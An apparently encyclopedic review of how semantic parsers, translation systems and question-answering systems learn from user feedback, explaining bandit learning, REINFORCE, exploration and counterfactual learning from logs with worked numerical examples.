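# Learning from user feedback in semantic parsing, machine translation and question answering

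## User feedback and the three tasks

In language technology, user feedback is evidence from a system's users about the quality of its output. Someone who asks a chat model a question may press a thumbs-down button, rephrase the question, or reply that a date in the answer is wrong. Developers can count these signals to see how a product is doing, and can also train on them to improve the system. Much of the research on training from feedback developed around three tasks: turning questions into database queries, translating text, and finding answers in documents. In all three, it is fairly clear what counts as a correct output, so researchers can check whether learning from users made a system better or only more popular.

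### The tasks and their scores

Semantic parsing means turning a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. Very often the formal language is SQL, the standard query language for databases that store their data in tables. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give a minimal example. A user asks "How many orders were placed in 2023?" and the system should write:

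`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`

A semantic parser has to turn "how many" into a count and "in 2023" into a condition on the year column. Most useful queries are longer. *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* (Iyer, Konstas and colleagues, 2017) includes the example of a request for a flight from San Diego to Toronto. The request needs a query that links flights to airports and airports to cities, once for each end of the journey.

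Semantic parsers are usually trained on questions paired with the correct queries. For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), eleven students annotated 10,181 questions on 200 databases. Training on such pairs, called supervised learning, adjusts the parser's parameters to make the annotated query more probable given the question. Machine translation and question answering use the same method with different pairs.

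The most common score for SQL is execution accuracy. *MCI-SQL* (2026) defines it as running the predicted query and the annotated query, and counting the prediction as correct only if the two results match exactly. Two differently written queries can therefore both be right. However, a wrong query can also return the right result by chance. For example, if every order in the test database dates from 2023, a query that ignores the year returns the right count. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) made small changes to correct queries, such as dropping a condition or replacing one comparison sign with another, and found that a single database failed to expose 5% of the altered versions. They proposed running each query on many generated databases instead. Spider's official method at the time compared queries clause by clause, which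 can mark correct queries wrong. Across 21 systems, its false negative rate averaged 2.5% and reached 8.1% in the worst case.

Machine translation systems learn from sentences paired with human translations. Take the Spanish sentence "El gato negro duerme en la silla de la cocina", with the reference translation "The black cat sleeps on the kitchen chair". BLEU, for two decades the standard automatic score, measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference. If p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four, then

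BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which is below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. If the system writes "The black cat sleeps on the kitchen table", seven of eight words match, as do six of seven pairs, five of six triples and four of five quadruples. The product of these four fractions is 0.5 and its fourth root is 0.84, which researchers usually write as 84. TER, the translation edit rate, is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. An edit can insert, delete or replace a word, or move a phrase. Lower scores are better, and one replacement with an eight-word reference gives a TER of 12.5%.

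Now suppose the system writes "The black cat is asleep on the kitchen chair", which is a good translation. Its BLEU is 43 and its TER 25%, so both measures rate it below the version with the wrong piece of furniture. Researchers compute these scores over whole test sets, where such errors only partly cancel out. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduce results from the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) on how closely automatic scores track human ratings. A variant of BLEU reached 0.725 on the organisers' scale, and the best evaluators built on large language models (LLMs) reached about 0.83. BLEU and TER are still used. *A Komi-Yazva–Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026), for example, reports both alongside an LLM's score. Older experiments on user feedback often had few other measures, so a gain of a point or two in BLEU is modest evidence that users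 got better translations.

In extractive question answering the system receives a question and a passage, and must pick out the stretch of the passage that answers the question. From the passage "The Tay Bridge opened in June 1878 and collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879", the answer to "When did the bridge collapse?" is "28 December 1879". The annotated pair consists of the question with its passage on one side and the marked answer on the other. Token F1 gives partial credit for overlap. It combines precision, the share of the output's words that belong to the annotated answer, with recall, the share of the annotated answer's words that the output contains:

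F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the system answers "December 1879", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. "June 1878" scores zero.

General chat models now do all three tasks, without a separate system for each. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human evaluation put Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of all other systems in 14 language pairs in WMT's main contest that year. On the general translation tests in *Hy-MT3*, LLM judges from two other companies gave Tencent's largest dedicated translator an average of 88.50 out of 100, compared with 92.08 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol when it reasons before answering and 71.09 for Microsoft Translator. The change in SQL generation since 2018 is just as large. The best model that Yu and colleagues tried on unfamiliar databases got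 12.4% of queries exactly right. On BIRD, a newer benchmark with larger and messier databases, Dave and colleagues put the best published result at 81.67% execution accuracy, from a system built around LLMs. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) notes that audits have found substantial errors in BIRD's annotations, so even that figure is uncertain.

Most of the classic feedback experiments, from about 2017 to 2022, used small, single-task models. Their scores are now outdated, but their methods are still useful for showing how to turn a user's signal into a training update and which signals carry enough information to be worth the effort.

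### What deployment adds

Annotated pairs are expensive, and they reflect what annotators imagined users would ask. One cheap way to collect them is to have crowd workers paraphrase machine-generated questions. Iyer and colleagues report an experiment with a calendar database in which this method could not generate 48% of the questions users asked. Question answering has a related problem. In some datasets the same person writes the question and marks the answer, and Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022), in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, point out that this poorly imitates someone looking for information. Translation systems can have to translate text on a subject for which they have no training pairs at all. The English-Spanish system in Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, was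 trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from parliamentary proceedings, film subtitles and other public text before it had to translate product titles on the shopping site eBay. A deployed system receives real questions or titles in their actual proportions, including new ones as the world changes.

Some users can judge outputs they could not have produced. A reader who lacks the patience to search a long article can still check an answer if the system highlights it in the passage, so Gao and colleagues regard question answering as well suited to feedback. A Spanish shopper with little English can see that a product title translated into Spanish is gibberish.

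This has limits. The shopper cannot easily tell whether a fluent title is also accurate. The task is even harder for database users, most of whom see a table of results but cannot read the query behind it. In an example from Iyer and colleagues, a user asks for papers at ACL 2016, a computational linguistics conference, and receives the ACL papers from every year. The result is of the right type and looks plausible. This user will miss some of the same errors as the researcher who tests a query on a single database.

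### Kinds of feedback

User feedback varies in three ways that matter for training. It may be explicit, meaning that the user gives a judgment on purpose, or implicit, meaning that the developer infers it from what the user does or says for other reasons. It may be a score alone, an indication of where the error is, or a correction that says or shows what the output should have been. The developer may use it immediately or store it in a log.

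One of the eBay titles in Kreutzer and colleagues advertises bean seeds: "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP". Berggold, Purple King and Top Crop are varieties. The machine translation into Spanish was "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". It leaves "Bean Bush" in English and splits the name Purple King, attaching "King" to the green variety. A shopper could respond to this title in several ways.

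| What the shopper does | Explicit or implicit | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the translation one star | Explicit | A low score for the whole title |
| Clicks on a different listing | Implicit | Perhaps a low score, perhaps nothing |
| Highlights "King" as an error | Explicit | Where one error lies |
| Rewrites the title before sending it to a friend | Implicit | A full correction |
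| Complains that Purple King is one variety | Explicit | The location of an error and part of the correction, in free text |

The boundaries between these types of feedback are not sharp. The same rewriting would be explicit feedback if the shopper had typed it into a box labelled "suggest a better translation". More informative feedback tends to take more effort, and a shopper who wants beans has little reason to correct the Spanish. Clicks take no extra effort, so they are plentiful, but their meaning is the least certain because the shopper may simply have preferred cheaper beans.

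To train on this feedback, the developer usually converts it into a reward, a number that stands for how good the output was. Five stars might become 1 and one star 0. Gao and colleagues replaced the user with a program that compared each answer with the annotated one, and used a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. The system is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given input. For the bean title, a policy might give the faulty translation a probability of 0.6, a version that keeps Purple King together 0.3, and everything else 0.1. Training should shift probability towards outputs with high reward. The single star is a reason to lower the 0.6, but it doesn't show which other outputs should become more likely. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, whose player learns only what the chosen arm pays.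 The shopper's rewritten title, by contrast, can serve as a new annotated pair.

A developer can update the policy after each judgment or small batch, so that the next user meets a slightly different system. Alternatively, the developer can store the inputs, the outputs shown and the feedback in a log and train on it later. For star ratings, eBay logged the original title, the translation and the rating. For clicks in search results, it also logged the shopper's query, which mattered a good deal for learning. Kreutzer and colleagues explain that companies like logs because they can test an update before customers see it and avoid the risk of showing them worse translations. Developers can also train on the same log several times. However, the log records the outputs of an older policy, which may rarely have produced what the new one would.

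### Users and paid annotators

Chat models get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a company pays people to compare outputs for the same prompt, fits a reward model that predicts which output people would prefer, and trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. "Policy" and "reward" mean the same here as in learning from users, but the feedback comes mostly from people who are paid to judge the outputs, not from users who needed an answer.

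In the eBay study, customers and paid bilingual annotators used the same five-star scale with different guidance. The annotators had written instructions, under which ratings of 1 to 4 depended on whether the information in the title had come through, and only the step from 4 to 5 depended on grammar and style. Customers saw a request to rate the translation, with no explanation of the stars, and their ratings could also reflect the photograph, the product or a late delivery. The bean title received an average of 1.0 from customers and 4.66 from annotators. The customers' rating seems harsh, since most of the information survives, but the annotators' seems generous, since their instructions reserved 4 and 5 for translations with nothing missing and this one splits Purple King in two.

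Payment and instructions give annotators a more uniform purpose but do not make their judgments correct. When ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English for *Hy-MT3*, their scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of nearly 16 points on a 100-point scale. When shown two translations of the same text, they agreed with the experts' final ranking 54.7% of the time on average, even though the experts had produced that ranking by revising the annotators' own scores.

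Paying annotators mainly gives a company control. It chooses which outputs they see, can have every output judged, and can ask them to compare several candidates. Users usually see only one output, and most can ignore a request to rate it. But users know what they meant by the question, which an annotator has to guess, and they find out whether the answer was useful. Iyer and colleagues divided the work accordingly. Users of their database interface marked results as right or wrong, and a hired worker who had passed a short SQL test wrote the correct query for each question with a wrong result.

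## Learning from a score for a single output

When a user marks a result as wrong and nobody writes the right one, the developer has only bandit feedback. The system showed one output y for an input x and received a score r(y), but the developer doesn't know the correct output or what score any other output would have received. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ twenty-word translations of a sentence, of which the user scores one.

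With an annotated pair, by contrast, the developer can raise the probability of the correct output even if the system would never have produced it. A reference translation also lets the developer compute a BLEU score for any output, and so use reinforcement learning methods that compare several outputs for the same input. In minimum risk training, for example, the developer samples several translations of a sentence, scores each one, and shifts probability from the worse ones to the better ones. This isn't possible when users rate only one output per input. It is possible in RLHF, because a reward model can score as many outputs as the developer samples.

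All the experiments in this section used simulated feedback. A program scored each output against a reference translation and gave the system only the score. The scores were perfectly consistent except where Nguyen and colleagues added artificial rater errors, so the results show what the methods can do under good conditions.

### From one score to an update

Training should make the average reward as high as possible. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and p(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to output y. The expected reward for input x is

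J(θ) = Σ p(y|x) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The full objective averages this over the inputs that users send. To raise J, the developer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y|x)

The reward does not depend on θ, so it doesn't matter how the user arrived at it. The difficulty is the sum, since nobody has scored nearly all of these outputs. A standard identity gets around this. The gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p, so p ∇log p can replace ∇p:

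∇J = Σ p(y|x) r(y) ∇log p(y|x)

This is now an average over outputs drawn from the policy itself, and a single draw gives an estimate of it. Statisticians call ∇log p the score function (no relation to the user's score), and the estimate is the score-function gradient. The learning rule built on it is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. As an online loop it has four steps:

1. Receive an input x.
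2. Sample an output y from the policy and show it to the user.
3. Observe the reward r(y).
4. Change the parameters: θ ← θ + α r(y) ∇log p(y|x), where α is the learning rate.

Take the bean title again, with probabilities of 0.6 for the faulty translation (A), 0.3 for the version that keeps Purple King together (B) and 0.1 for one other translation (C). Suppose users would give these translations rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41.

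A neural network computes a number called a logit for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The gradient of J on an option's logit is then its probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward:

| Translation | Probability | Reward | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (faulty) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.41) = −0.126 |
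| B (Purple King intact) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.41) = 0.117 |
| C (other) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.41) = 0.009 |

So A should become less likely and B more likely. But computing this table takes all three rewards, and the system gets only one, so its update depends on which translation it samples. The third column below gives the changes to the three logits under the plain rule, before multiplying by the learning rate.

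| Sampled | Chance | Update to A, B, C | Update after subtracting 0.41 from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.08, −0.06, −0.02 | −0.084, +0.063, +0.021 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.48, +0.56, −0.08 | −0.234, +0.273, −0.039 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.30, −0.15, +0.45 | −0.054, −0.027, +0.081 |

The plain updates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the true gradient. Six times in ten, however, the system samples A and makes the faulty translation more likely. With a learning rate of 1, its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.63. Because all the rewards are positive, each update makes the sampled output more likely, though a bad output gets a smaller increase. The correction has to come from the less frequent updates in which the system samples B. The update to A's logit has a standard deviation of 0.26, twice the size of its mean, so the gradient estimate has high variance.

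The last column shows the usual remedy, a baseline. The developer subtracts a number b from the reward, which makes the update (r(y) − b) ∇log p(y|x). The average update stays the same as long as b does not depend on the sampled output. Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ∇log p over the policy's own samples is zero, and so is b times that average. Individual updates do change. With b = 0.41, a reward of 0.2 is below the baseline, so sampling A now lowers its probability to 0.57. The standard deviation of the update to A's logit falls to 0.07.

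In practice, the expected reward of 0.41 is unknown because B and C may never have received a score. A common substitute is the running average of past rewards on all inputs, but this is crude. If that average were 0.41, a hard sentence's best available translation would be treated as a failure if it scored 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward from the source sentence and the words produced so far.

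Neither the score nor a running average shows which words led to the reward. The log-probability of a translation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and the update multiplies each word's gradient by the same number. Kreutzer and colleagues note in the eBay study that this treats all words as if they had contributed equally. A below-average score for the bean title counts against the correct "tres colores" as much as against the misplaced "King". The probability of "tres colores" can recover only over many titles, as the phrase appears in translations that users like.

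### Translation experiments with simulated scores

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) applied this kind of learning to whole sentences. A structured output has many interdependent parts, unlike the choice of one advert from a short list, for which companies already used bandit methods. The researchers had tuned a French-English statistical system, the type that preceded neural networks, on European Parliament proceedings and wanted to adapt it to news commentary. The system listed up to 5,000 candidate translations of each sentence, and learning adjusted the 15 weights that ranked them.

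After a hundred passes over 43,194 sentences, BLEU had risen from 25.79 to 27.05. Tuning the same weights on reference translations raised it to 28.54, so learning from scores achieved a little under half of that gain. But the bandit learning used about 4.3 million scores, while the tuning on references used only 1,057 sentence pairs. The paper also proves that if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero. That point need not be the best one, and the paper gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

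Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to neural networks and got much larger gains. On news commentary, learning from scores raised BLEU from 27.20 to 30.09 without a baseline and to 31.28 with a running average as the baseline. Continued training on the references reached 33.31. On transcripts of TED talks, scores raised BLEU from 24.35 to 28.54 without a baseline and to 30.24 with one. Adapting to news with scores also hurt performance on parliamentary text less than adapting with references, presumably in part because the scores changed the system less. BLEU on that text fell from 31.81 to 29.88 after training with scores and a baseline, and to 27.14 after training on references.

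These gains required many scores. The best result on news used about 755,000 scores for 40,000 sentences, or nearly nineteen per sentence. The researchers still needed some reference translations to decide which version of the model to keep.

Users could instead say which of two outputs is better. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* counts this as twice the work, since someone has to judge two outputs. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016) adapts the objective to such preferences, and Kreutzer and colleagues tried a neural version. It learned ten to a hundred times faster than it did from single scores, but gained at most 1.79 BLEU points on news commentary and 0.26 on TED talks.

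In a live service most sentences arrive only once. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to this by allowing a single pass over about 165,000 sentences from TED talks. With the critic as baseline, the average BLEU of individual sentences rose by 2.82 points for German-English and 1.08 for Chinese-English. More than 95% of these sentences had already occurred in the supervised training, so the improvement was mostly on familiar text. On unseen test sentences, ordinary BLEU rose by 1.82 and 0.86 points. Another supervised pass over the same sentences with references raised it by 1.48 and 1.18. Scores helped about as much as references here, probably because the system had already learned most of what it could from the references.

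### Exploration and its price

All these systems learned by sampling. If the bean policy always showed its most probable translation, users would only ever score A, and nobody would find out that B deserves 0.8. Showing less probable outputs to discover their value is called exploration, and showing whatever currently looks best is exploitation. (Gao and colleagues' question-answering system does without sampling and learns from its most probable answer.)

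For the bean title, exploration doesn't lower the average reward, because the most probable translation is also the worst. But a decent system's first choice is usually good. If A and B swapped rewards, always showing A would earn 0.8, while sampling would earn only 0.59 on average. Sampling does more harm in longer texts because the system samples word by word. If 95% of the sampled words are acceptable, only 36% of twenty-word sentences will contain no bad words.

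In *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017) reported that the quality of a German-English system fell by about 3 BLEU points when they switched on sampling and learning. The system needed about 40,000 scored sentences to recover. This result may be optimistic, because they had already trained their critic on feedback from the same development data. They had also limited exploration with a temperature, a number by which the system divides all logits before the softmax. Their temperature of 2/3 would change the bean policy's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

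They built this system for a contest that Amazon and Heidelberg University ran at WMT in 2017. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules. A server sent out 1,297,974 German product descriptions. A team's system returned one translation of each and received its sentence-level BLEU, a number between 0 and 1, before getting the next description. The hidden references came from editors who had polished translations for Amazon's website, often freely. For "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time", so a faithful "burning time: at least 40 hours" would have scored badly.

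One of the main measures was the sum of all scores, so every poor translation that a system produced while exploring counted against it.

| System | Sum of scores | Average per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the German text | 64,482 | 0.05 |
| Statistical system, frozen | 229,622 | 0.18 |
| Best statistical system that learned from scores | 225,535 | 0.17 |
| Neural system, frozen | 222,066 | 0.17 |
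| The same, learning from scores | 237,663 | 0.18 |
| The same, learning with a running-average baseline | 212,703 | 0.16 |
| University of Maryland, frozen, trained on selected data | 248,333 | 0.19 |
| Neural system trained on product references | 780,580 | 0.60 |

Only one learning system beat its own frozen version, by 7%. The running-average baseline, which had helped a lot in the French-English experiments, made the result worse than not learning. Sharaf and colleagues won without using the scores for training. They collected German sentences from the contest servers, selected the general-purpose training pairs that most resembled them, and trained on those pairs. A developer with a stream of user inputs can do the same without collecting ratings.

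The sum is a harsh measure because it includes the early losses. The organisers also tracked regret, the average shortfall against the system trained on product references. Most of the improvement came in the first 100,000 sentences, and the best learner got close to the Maryland system's regret by the end, but regret was still around 0.4 per sentence. The organisers inserted a fixed set of test sentences at intervals. On these, the frozen systems stayed ahead throughout on ordinary BLEU, although the learners could catch up on sentence-level BLEU, which was their reward.

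One safer way to explore is to choose among finished translation systems. In *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020) kept eight such systems and used simulated ratings only to learn which one to use. Users then see a complete translation from a trained system rather than a random string of words, though it may be the wrong system for the text. On a shuffled mixture of talks, patents and general text, a selector that used features of the source sentence reached 46.9 BLEU, compared with 34.2 for the best single system, and it started to make good choices after 100 to 200 sentences. However, the selector is limited to translations that the eight systems produce.

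### Reward or sharpening

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected that much of the gain in such experiments had nothing to do with the reward. If every output earns a reward of 1, the average update is zero, but each single update still raises the probability of whatever the policy has just sampled, and the policy mostly samples what it already favours. Chance gains therefore compound and concentrate probability on a few words, which the paper calls the peakiness effect. Earlier work on text generation had found that sharpening the distribution could by itself improve measured quality.

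In a test of the idea on a German-English system, training with a real reward raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, while training with a constant reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. Subtracting a baseline, which should have helped, stopped the learning.

Simulations suggested another problem, that reinforcement learning is slow to promote words the system ranks low. The researchers took realistic distributions over about 30,000 word pieces and gave one piece the highest reward. After 100,000 updates, that piece had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates. In their real system, when the first choice was wrong, the right word was in fourth place or lower about half the time. If so, reinforcement learning can fix little more than near misses, and a developer might do as well by reranking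 the system's top candidates.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments on two situations. When they trained on the same kind of text as before, they also found little to gain: BLEU went from 34.12 to 34.40 with a baseline. Then they took a German-English model trained on general text, mostly news, and adapted it to talks. Their results were very different:

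| Training on talks | BLEU | Increase in the probability of the most likely word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward, one sample | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, one sample, running-average baseline | 24.53 | 95% |
| BLEU reward, five samples per sentence | 27.08 | 104% |
| Reference translations | 29.38 | 25% |

Training with a constant reward sharpened the model's output distribution most, but it made the translations worse, so the best score was that of the starting model. A lower learning rate improved the score by only 0.09 points. Training on references sharpened the distribution least and improved the translations most, so sharpening cannot explain the improvement on unfamiliar text. Choshen and colleagues had trained and tested on data from the same collection that the model already knew, where it had little left to learn from the reward.

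The table also shows the disadvantage of bandit feedback. Scoring five samples per sentence gave 2.55 more BLEU points than scoring one, even when the single sample had a baseline. A single user cannot supply these extra scores as a reward model can.

In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply, a constant reward gained only 0.01 points on familiar text. This did not reproduce the 0.41 that started the argument, and any of several differences in set-up could explain why. They found that correct words could move up from the lowest ranks, especially with a baseline or a higher temperature. But on the talks a higher temperature lowered BLEU to 21.58 and a lower one raised it to 23.82, so more exploration did not help there. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), mentions a case where reinforcement learning improved BLEU but human judges saw no improvement. Neither group's experiments could have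 detected this, because both groups used BLEU as the reward and as the test.

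## Learning from logs of an earlier system

Only one of the systems that learned live in the Amazon contest beat its own frozen version, and in a real service customers would have read every bad translation the systems produced while learning. A company can avoid this by training a new version on a log and testing it before release. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, give speed as another reason to learn from logs, since updating a model between requests makes users wait.

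In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) give further reasons for learning offline. Some feedback is hostile or unrepresentative, and a live system trains on it before anyone has checked it. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to post abuse. Honest feedback can also make a system worse if the developer misinterprets it, for instance by attributing a low score to the wrong words. They add that most companies use their logs only once, to assess the system, which wastes a large supply of training data.

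The disadvantage of training on an earlier system's log is that users judged that system's choices. Researchers call this counterfactual learning, because the developer has to estimate what would have happened if the new system had been answering.

### Correcting for the old system's choices

Suppose the old system translated the bean title by sampling, with the same probabilities as before: 0.6 for the faulty translation A, 0.3 for B, which keeps Purple King together, and 0.1 for C. The developer is considering a new system with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the rewards are again 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the new system's average reward would be 0.65. The average reward in the log is only 0.41, because A makes up most of the log.

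Inverse propensity scoring (IPS), a method from the statistics of observational studies, removes this bias. The propensity q(y|x) is the probability with which the old system showed an output. IPS multiplies each logged reward by the new system's probability and divides it by the propensity:

V = (1/n) Σ r_t × p(y_t|x_t) / q(y_t|x_t)

The sum runs over the n entries in the log. For a log of 100 entries with the expected number of each translation, the calculation looks like this:

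| Translation | Entries | Reward | Weight p/q | Entries × reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 | 56 |
| C | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 | 5 |

The total is 65, or 0.65 per entry, which is correct even though the new system has never translated anything. The developer trains the new system by following the gradient of V, which multiplies each REINFORCE update by the same weight.

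IPS can be very noisy with long outputs, because the weight of a sentence is the product of the weights of its words. If the new system makes each of twenty words 1.2 times as probable as the old one did, the sentence gets a weight of about 38, and a few such sentences can dominate the estimate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, capping the weights at 1 and accepting some bias.

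*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) mentions an alternative that needs no propensities. The developer fits a reward model to the log and trains the new system on its predictions, so the new system's quality is limited by the reward model's accuracy. A "doubly robust" method combines the reward model with inverse propensity scoring (IPS). It uses the reward model's prediction for every output and corrects it with IPS wherever the log contains a real score.

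### When every propensity is 1

IPS requires the old system to have had some chance of showing every output that the new one might produce. Production translation systems usually don't meet this requirement because they always show their most probable output. That output then has a propensity of 1 and all others have a propensity of 0, so dividing by the propensity doesn't correct for the old system's choice of outputs.

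If the old system always showed A, the log contains only A, and IPS estimates the new system's average reward as 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, when the true value is 0.65. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that the shortfall equals the average reward the new system would get from outputs the old one never shows, which here is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.61. They report that large commercial systems still often choose outputs without randomness, because exploring so many options is inefficient and risky. Their solution is for ranked lists such as search results, where a user may click on any of several items, and it uses click probabilities in place of propensities. A translation system that shows a single output cannot use this method.

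Chat models usually sample their answers, so in principle their logs could support inverse propensity scoring (IPS), but only if the logs record the probability of each sampled answer. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which trains a language model on logged interactions, notes that an exact correction would require these probabilities and that its logs lack them.

Theorists had shown by 2010 that learning from a log is impossible in general if the old system did not explore. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tried it anyway. They began with the IPS formula and set every propensity to 1, which gives the deterministic propensity matching (DPM) objective:

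DPM = (1/n) Σ r_t p(y_t|x_t)

This objective rises when the new system gives more probability to any logged output with a reward above zero, even a badly rated one. Suppose the log holds the translations of two different sentences, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new system gives them probabilities a and b. The objective is then (0.9a + 0.1b)/2. Since the sentences are different, a and b can rise independently. The objective is highest at a = b = 1, so a system trained to the end would reproduce both translations every time, including the bad one.

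### Reweighting the log

The reweighted objective (DPM+R) divides by the total probability that the new system gives to the logged outputs:

DPM+R = Σ r_t p(y_t|x_t) / Σ p(y_t|x_t)

In the example, this is (0.9a + 0.1b)/(a + b), a weighted average of the two rewards. Raising the probability of the bad translation now lowers the average, because it reduces the good translation's share of the weight.

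| a | b | Plain objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

Reweighting subtracts the current weighted average, V, from each reward, much as the baseline does in online learning. The slope of the objective is (0.9 − V)/(a + b) with respect to a and (0.1 − V)/(a + b) with respect to b. In the second row of the table, V is 0.63, so a rises and b falls.

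The last row shows that once b is 0, the objective is 0.9 for any positive a, and its slope for a is zero. A system that almost never produces the good translation therefore scores as well as one that always does. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that this happens with any log. The reweighted objective reaches its maximum as soon as one output with the top reward has some probability and all outputs with lower rewards have none. If the log also contained a translation with a reward of 0.85, the objective would be highest when that translation's probability was also 0.

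The objective also doesn't control where the probability goes. If b falls from 0.3 to 0, that 0.3 goes to other translations of the second sentence, which may be even worse than the logged one. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a related failure in recommendation, where a policy can raise its reweighted estimate by moving away from the logged data altogether. In practice, developers stop training early, when the score on a validation set stops improving.

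Another option is to subtract a baseline directly, which Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence recommend so that training can discourage outputs with low rewards. If the developer subtracts the average reward of 0.5, the plain objective becomes (0.4a − 0.4b)/2. This is highest at a = 1 and b = 0, so maximising it still makes the good translation likely. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) provide some theoretical support in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, where they prove that, given enough data, estimates with the best constant baseline are at least as accurate as reweighted ones. However, their proof concerns evaluating a system, not training it, and assumes a log with known and varied propensities. A baseline also doesn't specify where the probability taken from the bad translation should go.

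### Adding a reward model

To guide that probability, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler added a reward model r̂, which they trained on the log to predict the reward of any translation. Their doubly controlled objective is

DC = (1/n) Σ [ (r_t − ĉ r̂_t) p̄_t + ĉ Σ r̂(x_t, y) p(y|x_t) ]

Here p̄_t is the reweighted probability of the logged output, and r̂_t is its predicted reward. The inner sum runs over all candidate translations of the sentence and gives the average reward that the model predicts for the new system. The first term corrects the prediction for the one output that has a real score.

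Suppose the reward model predicts a reward of 0.2 for the bad translation in the example, 0.6 for a second candidate and 0.05 for a third, and that ĉ is 1. Moving a probability of 0.3 from the bad translation to the second candidate raises the inner sum by 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.12. Moving it to the third candidate lowers the sum by 0.045. The system can therefore learn to give more probability to a translation that no user has seen, if the reward model ranks the candidates correctly.

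The number ĉ scales the predicted rewards. The researchers tried a fixed value of 1 and a value calculated to minimise variance, which is the covariance of the real and predicted rewards divided by the variance of the predicted rewards. This second value exceeds 1 when good translations are better than predicted and bad ones are worse.

### Translation experiments with logged scores

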